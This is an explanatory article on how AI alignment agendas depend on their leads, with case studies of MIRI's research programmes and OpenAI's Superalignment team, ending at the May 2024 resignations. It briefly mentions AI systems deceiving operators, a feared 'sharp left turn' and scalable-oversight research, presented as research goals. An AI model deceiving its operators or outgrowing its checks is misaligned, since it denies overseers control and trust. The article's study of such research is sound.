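# Key-person dependence in AI alignment research: agendas that faltered when their leads left

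## How a research agenda comes to depend on one person

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend, and keep doing so once the systems become more capable than the people checking them. This work is part of technical AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) defines as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from doing the world serious unintended harm. Some alignment researchers work at the companies that build the largest models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Others work at small non-profits, in universities, at government institutes or alone on a grant.

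Much of this work comes in agendas. A research agenda is a set of problems, with a view of why they matter and how researchers might solve them, that people pursue over several years. Its research lead is the person who decides which of the problems to take up, judges the results and answers for the work. Key-person dependence is the condition in which losing one or two people would stop or seriously damage an agenda or a whole organization. (Software engineers have a grimmer name for a related quantity, the truck factor: the smallest number of people whose loss would leave a project unable to continue.)

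Several alignment agendas have lost their leads, including agendas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit in Berkeley), OpenAI, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It is hard to establish whether the work suffered *because* the leads left.

Many agendas don't depend on any one person. The largest in Arb Research's review is "iterative alignment", which means nudging existing models towards better behaviour by optimising their outputs. Teams at most of the big companies do it, with more than 500 full-time people by the review's rough estimate, and nobody leads it, so no single resignation could end it. The learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned, has only three full-time people by the same review's estimate. Both figures are rough because the reviewers spent about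 two hours on each entry and used only public information, but even large errors would not close the gap.

Whether an agenda outlasts its lead also depends a good deal on how the agenda is defined. The review's *Methodology* page lists three things that can hold an agenda together: similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". It describes the 2025 list as less "charisma-based" than the previous one and sorted more by type of solution. If an agenda is defined as whatever a certain researcher's group does, it ends by definition when she quits, but somebody else could carry on an agenda defined by its problems.

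### What a lead does

yams, Jones and colleagues, in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), drew on 31 anonymous interviews for MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with established mentors. They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each one. Amplifiers manage people and projects, often as lieutenant to someone with a stronger sense of what is worth studying. Connectors choose between whole directions of research, and they choose on the strength of original, high-level ideas.

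A lead's job is closest to the Connector's, but people with other temperaments can also be leads. The same authors class Chris Olah, who heads research on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) at Anthropic, as an Iterator.

A good Iterator who is asked whether a lie detector trained on one model also works on another will have an experiment, a result and two ideas for a follow-up within a few weeks. But somebody had already decided that lie detection deserved four people's time for half a year, and when the result is ambiguous, somebody has to decide whether to try again or drop the whole line of research. A capable team member can be excellent at running such studies for years without ever having to make that decision.

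The way small groups hire makes it likely that only the lead will ever set the research direction. Most small labs, yams and colleagues found, grew up around the concrete vision of one Connector, who started the organization to build a team to pursue those ideas. Such labs want Iterators and have very little demand for a second Connector. Even a highly respected Connector may fit badly, because the leadership has to endorse their particular ideas. Growing organizations similarly told the interviewers that they needed managers who could collaborate and compromise, while existing leaders could supply the research vision.

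Each of these hires makes sense, because a group of five can't work well with two people trying to take it in different directions. But after several years of such hires, only one person on the team has practised the lead's part of the work. This can happen without anyone being vain or careless, because the founder hired sensibly for the next project each time.

### What a lead may carry alone

A lead may be the only person with judgement about which problems to pursue, tacit knowledge, standing within the organization, or the trust of funders and recruits.

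Researchers talk most about the lead's judgement, which they usually call research taste. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, calls it perhaps the "most essential and elusive" skill to cultivate. He means the ability to spot promising directions, give projects a sensible scope and set priorities without constant guidance. A team that has lost it finishes the experiments already planned but doesn't start any substantial new work.

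Tacit knowledge is what a researcher knows how to do or judge but has not written down. Every laboratory relies on some of it, and this field actively rewards it. Experienced Iterators, according to yams and colleagues, often work by intuition. They can predict how an experiment will turn out and act on findings without formalizing them. Safety teams at the large companies were especially keen to hire people who could complete a whole series of experiments without formalizing the intermediate results. Working this way is fast but leaves little for a newcomer to read. The loss shows when a successor spends months on something the old lead could have ruled out in an afternoon.

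Internal standing is a lead's power to obtain staff, money and computing time inside an organization. It matters most in big companies, where a safety team competes with many others. Arb Research puts safety staff below 5% of the total at all five of the large companies it covers. Some of the larger organizations in Teichman's interviews had room for more people but could not add them because of internal rules on head count. Someone has to secure these resources every year, and if the person who used to do so has left, vacancies stay open, requests for computing time wait, and managers reassign the remaining researchers to other work.

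An agenda also depends on its lead for trust. Organizations that can't risk a bad hire look for direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose reputation they know. MATS found this counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Funders are similar. Those who spoke to yams and colleagues preferred proposals on a few established directions, such as the agendas of MATS mentors, to many speculative new ones. A well-known lead therefore vouches for the agenda to funders and for the junior staff to their next employers. When that lead leaves, grants lapse at renewal and good applicants go elsewhere.

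A researcher who changes employer takes her judgement, her tacit knowledge and most of her reputation with her. But she loses her standing inside the old company, which no one else can use, and negotiates new standing when she signs her next contract. A lead who has lost every internal argument may therefore still be able to run the agenda somewhere else.

### What can happen to the work

People tend to say an agenda "died" for several different outcomes. An agenda has *stalled* if it makes no progress, *narrowed* if people pursue fewer of its problems, and *ended* if no one works on it any more. *Faltered* covers all three. A *moved* agenda stops at one organization and continues at another because its lead went there. To the organization left behind, a move can look like an ending. For the field as a whole, it may set the work back a few months or not at all, and it could even help if the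 new employer gives the work more support.

Public silence is weak evidence for any of them. Arb Research keeps one list of organizations and agendas that are active but published no technical safety work that year, and another, called the "Graveyard", of those known to be inactive. For most of the agendas on these lists, the reviewers also asked the people involved about work they might have missed. This check is especially sensible for company research, because a team can spend a year on work its employer will not let it publish.

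### Reading a departure

If a lead resigned in June and her old team published nothing by December, many people would naturally conclude that the team could not manage without her.

But if the central idea had stopped working the previous autumn, she would probably have known before anyone outside the group, because the lead sees the results first, and she would have had good reason to leave. If the company had been refusing her computing time for a year, the agenda would have stalled before she left, and her resignation would have been another consequence of the refusal. The silence in December shows much about how far the team needed her only if she left for a reason unrelated to the state of the work, such as her husband taking a job in another country.

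All of these look alike from outside, and the people who know which one happened are rarely neutral. Someone who resigns in a dispute has a motive to say that they lost support, while the managers who stayed have a motive to say that priorities had changed or that the results were disappointing, though both may be sincere. What people wrote before the departure deserves more weight than what they wrote afterward, because nobody yet had a departure to explain.

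An agenda can be both failing and dependent on its lead. A struggling programme may need its lead more than a healthy one does, because it needs someone with the judgement to change direction. But given the alternative explanations, the fact that an agenda stopped after its lead left isn't enough to show that it stopped because she left. Three questions help to determine whether her departure was the cause, and every case calls for all three.

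The dates of papers, earlier resignations and the lead's own published doubts help establish whether an agenda had already slowed before its lead left. If the last substantial result came out eighteen months before the departure, the departure explains little of the slowdown, though it may still explain why nobody revived the work.

A budget cut, a reorganization or a change of company strategy around the time a lead leaves can stop an agenda on its own. So can progress elsewhere, such as a new kind of model that makes the old problems less interesting. A single event, such as a dispute with management, can also make several leads leave at once. Having a second person who can run the agenda therefore adds little protection if the same dispute would drive out both.

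The best evidence of how much an agenda depended on its lead comes from a handover, in which the lead transfers decisions, knowledge and relationships to a named successor. If the successor had similar resources and the work continued, the agenda depended on the old lead less than people supposed. If the successor knew the work well but could not get staff or computing power, this suggests that the agenda faltered because it lost the lead's standing or the company's interest, not the lead's judgement. If nobody took over, we can only guess how a successor would have done, so the case should carry less weight.

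Some alignment research agendas may have few people who could take over if their lead left. At least three of the roughly 70 agendas in Arb Research's 2025 review have only one person listed as working on them. Steve Byrnes studies human social instincts as a guide to building safe AI, Abram Demski works on how a system could modify itself without losing its goals, and Jeremy Gillen works on one part of the research into AI systems that accept correction. Other people wrote some of the papers listed under these agendas, so the three are not necessarily the only contributors.

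Hiring from outside rarely fills the gap. yams and colleagues judged it "nearly impossible" to recruit Connectors for AI safety from the general population, because people learn to reason about the subject best by doing it for a long time, preferably in argument with experts who have little time to spare. Connectors are also hard to identify in advance. Most interviewees trusted only extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks.

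In more recent accounts, Teichman's interviewees also described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others, and said that each can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality drops. The organizers' *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that participants in a small February 2026 summit for leaders in the field broadly agreed in their memos that talent, not money, was the binding constraint on AI safety. Promoting junior researchers is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to know whom to promote. Organizations told Teichman that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. A deputy who has spent years working with the same lead may never have had to work independently.

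## Two research programmes that ended at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up two research programmes in four years. It launched the first, a list of problems about machine learning, in July 2016, and three of the list's four authors had left by the following July. It began the second in 2017, kept nearly all of the results private, and announced in December 2020 that the work had "largely failed". The leads of the second programme stayed but lost confidence in it.

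Before 2016 MIRI mostly worked on what it calls agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. A typical question is how such a reasoner should assign a probability to a mathematical claim it hasn't had time to prove. This research went on alongside both the other programmes, so it makes a useful comparison.

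### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

The 2016 agenda was a hedge for the case in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and develops fairly directly from the machine learning of the day. MIRI's older research, on agent foundations, assumes little about when advanced AI will arrive or how people will build it. According to MIRI's July announcement, *New paper*, researchers would spend about half their time on the new problems and half on the old ones.

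*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* described eight problems. Jessica Taylor was the official lead, and her co-authors were Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Three of the problems are about keeping people involved in a system's decisions: how it can notice that it doesn't know enough to decide, how it can imitate a human doing a difficult task, and how it can help a human supervisor judge its work. The other five are about systems that act without supervision. Such a system needs goals about the world rather than its sensor readings, and concepts that leave out strange borderline cases. It should also have few side effects, stop once it has done well enough, and have no incentive to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources.

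The first problem on the list, inductive ambiguity identification, shows what these problems were like. Taylor and her co-authors illustrated it with tanks, which they took from an old parable in the field. Suppose an army trains a program to tell Soviet tanks from American ones with 200 photographs, but every Soviet tank was photographed in sunshine and every American tank under cloud. At least two rules fit all 200 pictures, one based on the tank's shape and one that labels the tank in any bright picture as Soviet. The second rule is simpler, so the program may well learn it and then label an American tank on a sunny day as Soviet with great confidence. The problem is to build a program that notices it has never seen an American tank in sunshine and asks a person before it answers.

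This is easy with two rules. The program keeps every rule that fits the labelled examples, finds a picture on which those rules disagree, has a person label it, and discards the rules that got it wrong. One labelled photograph of an American tank in sunshine eliminates the brightness rule. Researchers call this active learning, and by 2016 they had published a good deal about it. But their guarantees usually assumed either that the candidate rules were very simple or that the program would be used on the same sort of pictures it was trained on.

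Neither assumption holds for a system that is trying to learn what people value. If it keeps all of its enormous number of candidate rules, at least one will give a different answer from the rest in nearly every case, and the system will never stop asking questions. If it keeps only a few, the right one may not be among them. The cases also change, because the Soviets may hear about the program and start disguising their tanks. The paper also aims for far stronger guarantees than ordinary machine learning offers, such as no significant mistakes after a certain period, so a method that was right 95% of the time would not be enough.

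### Slow progress, then departures

Taylor described her progress in a 2017 personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS abbreviates the title of the 2016 paper). She had worked out some concrete ideas about ambiguity identification but now thought this line of research looked like a dead end, though she wasn't very confident of that. On many of the other problems, she and a few colleagues had gained a slightly better but still vague understanding, which had not led to any concrete progress.

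Taylor's main explanation was that the problems were very hard. She also thought she had chosen them for the wrong reasons. She had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, which usually meant that an existing method had a known flaw and there was some vague reason to hope for a better one, such as that humans manage somehow. There were better reasons to work on the problems in agent foundations. Before anyone knew how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematics, a researcher could have a strong intuition that some method would get the answers right in the long run, and could recognise a good solution on seeing it. But Taylor was not sure that the problem of giving a machine goals about the world had a recognisable mathematical statement at all. She had come to suspect that people's existing ideas about several of her problems were confused, in which case formalising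 them would not help.

Although Taylor was officially the lead, she "mostly did other things in that time period", and she conceded that this had made the official story somewhat misleading. Around September 2016 she was working on logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. In November and December she was trying to understand why Yudkowsky disagreed with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. She then worked on a problem in the theory of induction, and after that on social epistemology and strategy until April 2017. (She dates the last two to 2016, which must be a slip.) She thought this was mostly the right use of her time, because she expected the other projects to be more valuable.

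Critch was the first of the authors to leave. His CV from early 2017 lists his job at MIRI as 2015–2016 and his research post at the University of California, Berkeley, as starting in 2017 (Critch, 2017). Taylor and LaVictoire left later in 2017, and MIRI announced both departures in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Yudkowsky stayed, but some of his ideas were already going into MIRI's next programme.

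Some people who followed MIRI said the agenda came to nothing because its researchers left. The departures also affected MIRI's spending. It had planned to spend $2.1–2.5 million in 2017. In December it expected to spend only about $1.9 million, because high turnover among researchers had left it with fewer net additions to the team than budgeted. The final figure, in MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), was just below $2.1 million. The largest deviation from the budget came from the researchers on this agenda moving on, "on good terms", to other projects.

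But the work was already going badly before Taylor and LaVictoire left. In March 2017 Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, scored its recent progress in five areas and forecast the year ahead. He rated the biggest result achieved or expected in each area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The numbers below are from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). MIRI classed most research on the machine-learning agenda as either error tolerance or value specification.

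| Area | Predicted for 2016 | Achieved in 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about smarter systems) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The forecasts in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. Soares based them partly on how many hours people would spend on each area, so a low number may only mean that few people would work on it. He also expected fewer new public results overall that year. His forecasts of 1 could be badly wrong, as the row for Vingean reflection shows. In the 2016 results, which are more informative, only error tolerance and value specification fell short of his predictions, and they did so before Taylor and LaVictoire left. Those results still aren't a clean test of the agenda,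 because it was only announced in July and shared both categories with older work.

The same strategy post supports Taylor's account of her own time. In April 2017 MIRI listed her among three people who had recently been studying how a reasoning procedure might give rise to parts with aims of their own, a topic MIRI considered closer to agent foundations. Critch describes his research at MIRI as bounded reasoning and open-source game theory, which deals with programs that can read each other's code. Neither topic is among the eight problems. An outside reviewer who had thought the turn to machine learning was a mistake concluded, in *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018), that most of MIRI's published work still looked like agent foundations. He could judge only the published work, but the agenda probably never got close to half of the researchers' time.

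The best explanation for why the 2016 agenda received less attention is the one MIRI gave afterwards, that the work had turned out "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. Taylor's explanation was much the same. A lack of money is an unlikely cause, since MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its total for the year before. MIRI also reported that its senior staff now thought advanced AI likely to come sooner than they had believed, and put more weight on its resembling present-day machine learning. The 2016 agenda had been designed for that situation, so this change of view should have brought it more attention.

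There was no handover, so nobody knows how the work would have gone under a committed successor. MIRI had hoped to recruit for the machine-learning side. It announced four new full-time researchers in the same newsletter as the two departures, but at least three of the new researchers went into agent foundations. Ryan Carey, an assistant researcher who had written on whether AI systems would accept correction, also left, and MIRI reported that he was going to work with Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute.

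A different kind of lead might have got further. Taylor wrote that she strongly prefers theory to experiment, and that these problems turned out not to suit a purely theoretical approach. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others had published a partly overlapping list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, at about the same time, and they meant to study their problems by experimenting on existing systems. MIRI had few people who could have worked that way, so the problems may have been intractable mainly for the sort of people it employed. Soares later said that MIRI had until then only known how to use an unusual type of mathematician.

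This would still be a matter of fit, which was poor from the start. The departures made it less likely that anyone at MIRI would come back to the problems after a bad first year, but they did not interrupt a working programme. In late 2018 MIRI wrote that it still revisited the problems regularly, so the agenda had narrowed almost to nothing before it ended. It did not continue elsewhere either. Taylor went on thinking about machine learning and safety without concentrating on the eight problems, Critch took up other questions at Berkeley, and The Org's career profile *Patrick LaVictoire* lists machine-learning jobs at Lyft, Apple and Upstart.

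### The private programme, 2017 to 2020

MIRI began its next programme in early 2017, based on ideas from Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI mathematician who had started on a forerunner of the work in about 2015. Soares (2018), in *2018 update*, described the programme's aims in general terms and gave almost no technical detail. Nearly all modern AI comes from gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network a little at a time until the network performs well, but leaves its makers with little idea of how it does so. MIRI wanted to find another basis for such systems, one that people could understand from the outset. The new method had to be about as general as gradient descent, but could be slower and harder to use. The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and ran experiments on some of the deeper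 alignment problems. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

Soares expected the new programme to depend less on a few people's judgement than agent foundations did. MIRI had always required new researchers to match its research taste very closely. He said the new work seemed to "give out its own guideposts", so MIRI could relax that requirement somewhat, and it set out to hire good engineers from a variety of backgrounds. Its spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, though the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

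In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress and some disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He didn't know whether they had carried out the research badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. The slow pace was also part of the reason, because he thought advanced AI might arrive before a slow approach produced results. He thought alignment researchers would do better to drop a project that was going too slowly and look for one with a real chance.

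In this case the departures came after MIRI had decided to give up its 2017 programme. MIRI said some researchers were leaving because it was turning away from the lines of work that had suited them, while others would try to rescue the programme or move on to new experiments. Lack of money can't have been the cause, since Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had given MIRI $4.38 million that year alone. The pandemic disrupted the staff, many of whom spent the year living and working together in the countryside. But they said this had made their research faster, with shorter cycles of trial and feedback, and they counted the decision to give up the programme as the biggest change of course to come out of it. The move may have brought the decision forward, but there's no sign that it made the research fail.

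All of this comes from MIRI itself. For Taylor's agenda, an outsider can compare the lead's explanation with a published paper, forum posts, forecasts and scores, but for the private programme there are only two annual reports and the judgement of two people who had strong reasons to want it to succeed. Their admission is credible because it was embarrassing, but we can't tell from it when progress stalled or on which part of the work.

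The programme depended on Soares and Yudkowsky, though neither resigned. Many of the staff, and Soares too, still had some hope for the theory, but the programme lost its central place once he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it. In a university department, those who still believed in it could have continued for years on their own grants. Whether that would have been better depends on whether Soares and Yudkowsky were right. If they were, MIRI's dependence on them saved a number of able people several years of work on a project that wasn't going to succeed. If the idea was sound and they had carried it out badly, it mattered a great deal whether someone else could take it over.

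### Whether anyone else could have resumed it

In 2018, somebody who wanted to resume Taylor's agenda could read the paper, her posts on ambiguity identification, and her explanation of why she had given up. Taylor still recommended the paper to newcomers. MIRI's own researchers had all of this and the money to use it, but they mostly worked on other things. This suggests that good documents don't do much for an agenda when people think its problems are too hard.

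The private programme had a different difficulty, because its results stayed inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares set out this "nondisclosed-by-default" policy in 2018 for several reasons. Ideas that make AI easier to understand might also make it more powerful, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones will. Researchers who worried about this were avoiding whole areas of thought, and said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that they would get much from half-finished ideas.

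Soares supported that last point with an example from physics. Michael Faraday recorded his understanding of electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed it in a few equations. Soares argued that most scientists could wait for the equations, and that MIRI's work was at best still at the stage of Faraday's notes, so MIRI didn't need to press it on anybody until someone had distilled it.

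The Faraday example works less well for a programme that stops halfway. Soares himself recounts that Maxwell arrived at his equations by reading Faraday, so the notes were very useful to at least one other person. An agenda can survive without a wide readership, but it needs one or two people who are able and willing to continue it. When the work is private, those people must already be inside the organization or known to it. Soares did say he could imagine sharing unfinished work with a project that cared about the common good, took security seriously and had a strong interest in this type of research, and he invited outsiders with similar interests to get in touch or apply for a job. He also admitted that keeping work private would make it harder for MIRI to attract and assess new researchers and would reduce outside criticism, and that people elsewhere might waste time rediscovering what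 MIRI already knew.

Someone at another institution in 2021 would have known the general themes, the choice of programming language and that the programme hadn't worked. That isn't enough to resume a programme, or even to avoid repeating one, because an outsider can't tell which of Soares's three possible explanations was correct. If the theory was flawed, the loss is small, though a short account of the flaw would save the next group some trouble. Secrecy does the most harm if the theory was sound and the execution was poor, since a better team could then have succeeded with the same ideas.

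People inside MIRI were in a much better position, and some of them tried. MIRI continued to support the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. This was the closest either programme came to a handover, but it is a poor test of one, because the leads had turned most of their attention to other plans and MIRI has not announced any revival. It does show that the programme narrowed before it ended, and did not stop on the day Soares declared it a failure. Better notes might have increased the number of possible successors, although MIRI had chosen to keep that number small for safety reasons.

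### Agent foundations after MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a plan its leaders could believe in. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive in late 2023, set out the new strategy at the start of 2024. Policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better.

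The leaders had changed their minds because they had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because in 2023 the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the leaders expected. Soares and Yudkowsky had by then concluded that humanity shouldn't be attempting technical alignment at all at its present level of ability. One dissenter at MIRI argued publicly that research was still what the institute did best in the medium and long term, and that it should keep a substantial focus on it.

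This left agent foundations researchers at an organization that had put its main hopes elsewhere, though nobody had declared their programme a failure and the 2020 decision had not been aimed at it. Two of the pieces of public work that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 were close to agent foundations. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner is considering. MIRI's undated *Our Team* page still lists Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski as research staff. The page names Bourgon as chief executive, so it can't be older than late 2023.

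The leads had little time even before the new strategy. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes a small team that worked at MIRI from September 2022. It began by trying to characterize the "sharp left turn", MIRI's name for a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. Soares mentored the team loosely. The researchers talked to him for about four hours a day in one week out of every six, a format Kwa found pretty strange.

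Parts of the work have continued. Two of the one-person agendas in Arb Research's 2025 review have roots at MIRI. Demski's question about self-modification goes back to MIRI's 2014 agenda. Gillen, who joined Kwa's team in early 2023, studies systems that accept correction, the subject of an early MIRI paper written mainly by Soares. The review also includes Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, for which she and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy was a MIRI research associate, not a full-time employee, so MIRI's change of priorities threatened her agenda less.

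Unlike the private programme, these lines of research had years of published papers and forum posts, and several researchers who had learned to choose their own problems. That probably helped the research continue after MIRI lost enthusiasm for it, though it still had few researchers.

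## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted just over ten months. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 with two well-known leads, publicly promised it computing power, and broke it up in May 2024, within days of both leads resigning. MIRI's leads had said that their research was too hard or had failed, but neither of OpenAI's leads said this about theirs, and one complained that the company had not given the work enough support.

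### The launch and the pledge

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment research, led the team. Leike had joined OpenAI in early 2021, according to VentureBeat, and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that most of his existing team moved into the new one. Sutskever and Leike gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people.

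Companies mostly aligned their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. This stops working when an answer is too complicated for people to judge, such as a million lines of unfamiliar code.

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever set out a plan to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher and then run it on a huge scale. To make sure they could trust it, they proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight) and studying how models generalize from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

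This work would need a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike wrote at the time that this was not a small amount.

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. That amount would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more. If the total doubled, 10% of it would be enough to keep the promise. The promise also didn't reserve the computing power for the Superalignment team. OpenAI called the team its main bet in basic research on the problem but expected many other teams to contribute. Later reports often described the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing power for the team, which is more than OpenAI promised.

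### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., December 2023), studied whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full abilities of a much stronger system. The researchers had no superhuman system to test, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

First they trained the small model on correct answers and had it label a new set of examples, on which it made plenty of mistakes. Then they trained the large model on those labels. Finally they trained the large model on the correct answers instead, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

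performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the questions right, and the large model gets 80% after training on correct labels but 70% after training on the small model's labels. The large model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%. If it had copied the small model's answers, including the mistakes, it would have recovered none of it. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better than that because a large model has already learned a lot from its original training text, so the small model's labels may only need to show it which task to do, not how to do it.

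The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 sets of language questions (on subjects such as ethics and common sense), solving chess puzzles, and predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. The student models beat their supervisor models in almost every case.

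With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, ordinary training recovered about 25% of the gap on the median language task. A simple change, rewarding the student for being confident in its own answer even when the label disagreed, raised this to nearly 80%. It made the student less likely to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of their experiments while developing their methods, so they probably hadn't just tuned the method to fit the test.

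Results were worse on the other tasks. In chess, large models learned almost nothing from the smallest supervisors through ordinary training. Adding two intermediate-sized models, each labelling examples for the next, improved the results. Neither method worked on ChatGPT's preference data, where ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is the most worrying result, because companies rely on predictions of human preferences to align their models.

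The comparison with superhuman AI is also imperfect. A superhuman model will probably understand very well how people think, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's mistakes. GPT-4's training data also included many examples of people doing these tasks well, but nobody can supply examples of superhuman work. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes its methods as proofs of concept and does not recommend deploying them.

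Still, it was a good first paper for a five-month-old team. It came out within a month of the crisis that removed Sutskever, so the team had probably done much of the work while it still had both leads.

### The board crisis and the computing budget

In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him and told him the news. When the staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board. In May 2026 Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman for the directors, RTÉ reported. If that year ended with the firing, he was already gathering evidence when OpenAI announced the Superalignment team.

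Sutskever never returned to work. Some reports said he co-led the team remotely, but people who knew the team's work told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that he had no access to it and did not help direct it after Thanksgiving. Leike therefore led the team alone for nearly six months.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the fullest account of those months, based on interviews with about half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter. Teams that started something new between reviews could request extra capacity, which staff called "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that Superalignment's regular budget never came close to the promised 20%, and that senior managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among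 those involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

The team never learned whether the promised 20% of compute meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 without breaking its promise. The refused flex requests are better evidence of poor support, because they don't depend on what the pledge meant. They would be stronger evidence if we knew how often OpenAI refused other teams, which probably also wanted more chips than they got.

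Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to secure its share of computing power. Leike was a respected researcher but evidently had much less internal standing than a co-founder. Five of the sources said that the team had more trouble getting computing power after the board crisis, as we would expect if it had depended on Sutskever.

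One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If so, Sutskever couldn't get the team what it wanted even when he was chief scientist and a board member, and losing him explains much less of what went wrong. Both accounts could be partly true if the team was short of chips from the start and then got even fewer. The quarterly allocations before and after November would settle the matter, but they aren't public.

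All of these people spoke anonymously. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested equity if they criticised the company, and some of the sources also feared for their jobs. They took a risk by talking, which makes their accounts more credible. But people who know the same small team also talk to one another, so the five matching accounts are not fully independent.

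OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to him publicly, thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. The approach they described relied mainly on rigorously testing the models OpenAI was building, and much less on working out in theory how to control future ones. That is a defensible approach to AI safety, but it left a much smaller role for a team meant to prepare for superintelligence.

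That summer, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the 20% pledge, in a letter that requested an answer by 13 August (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). On 1 August, Altman wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", as it had said the previous July. But the July 2023 pledge was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI had described its work on the safety of current products as additional to that. OpenAI could meet Altman's version largely through work that Superalignment had never been responsible for.

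### The resignations of May 2024

Accounts differ on when Leike resigned. Kahn writes that he announced it on Friday 17 May, two days after Sutskever's departure. But Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates his first post, which read only "I resigned", to Wednesday 15 May. VentureBeat also places that post shortly after Sutskever's announcement. An Associated Press story in the Manila Bulletin gives Thursday as Leike's last day. He published his reasons on Friday, which may explain Kahn's date.

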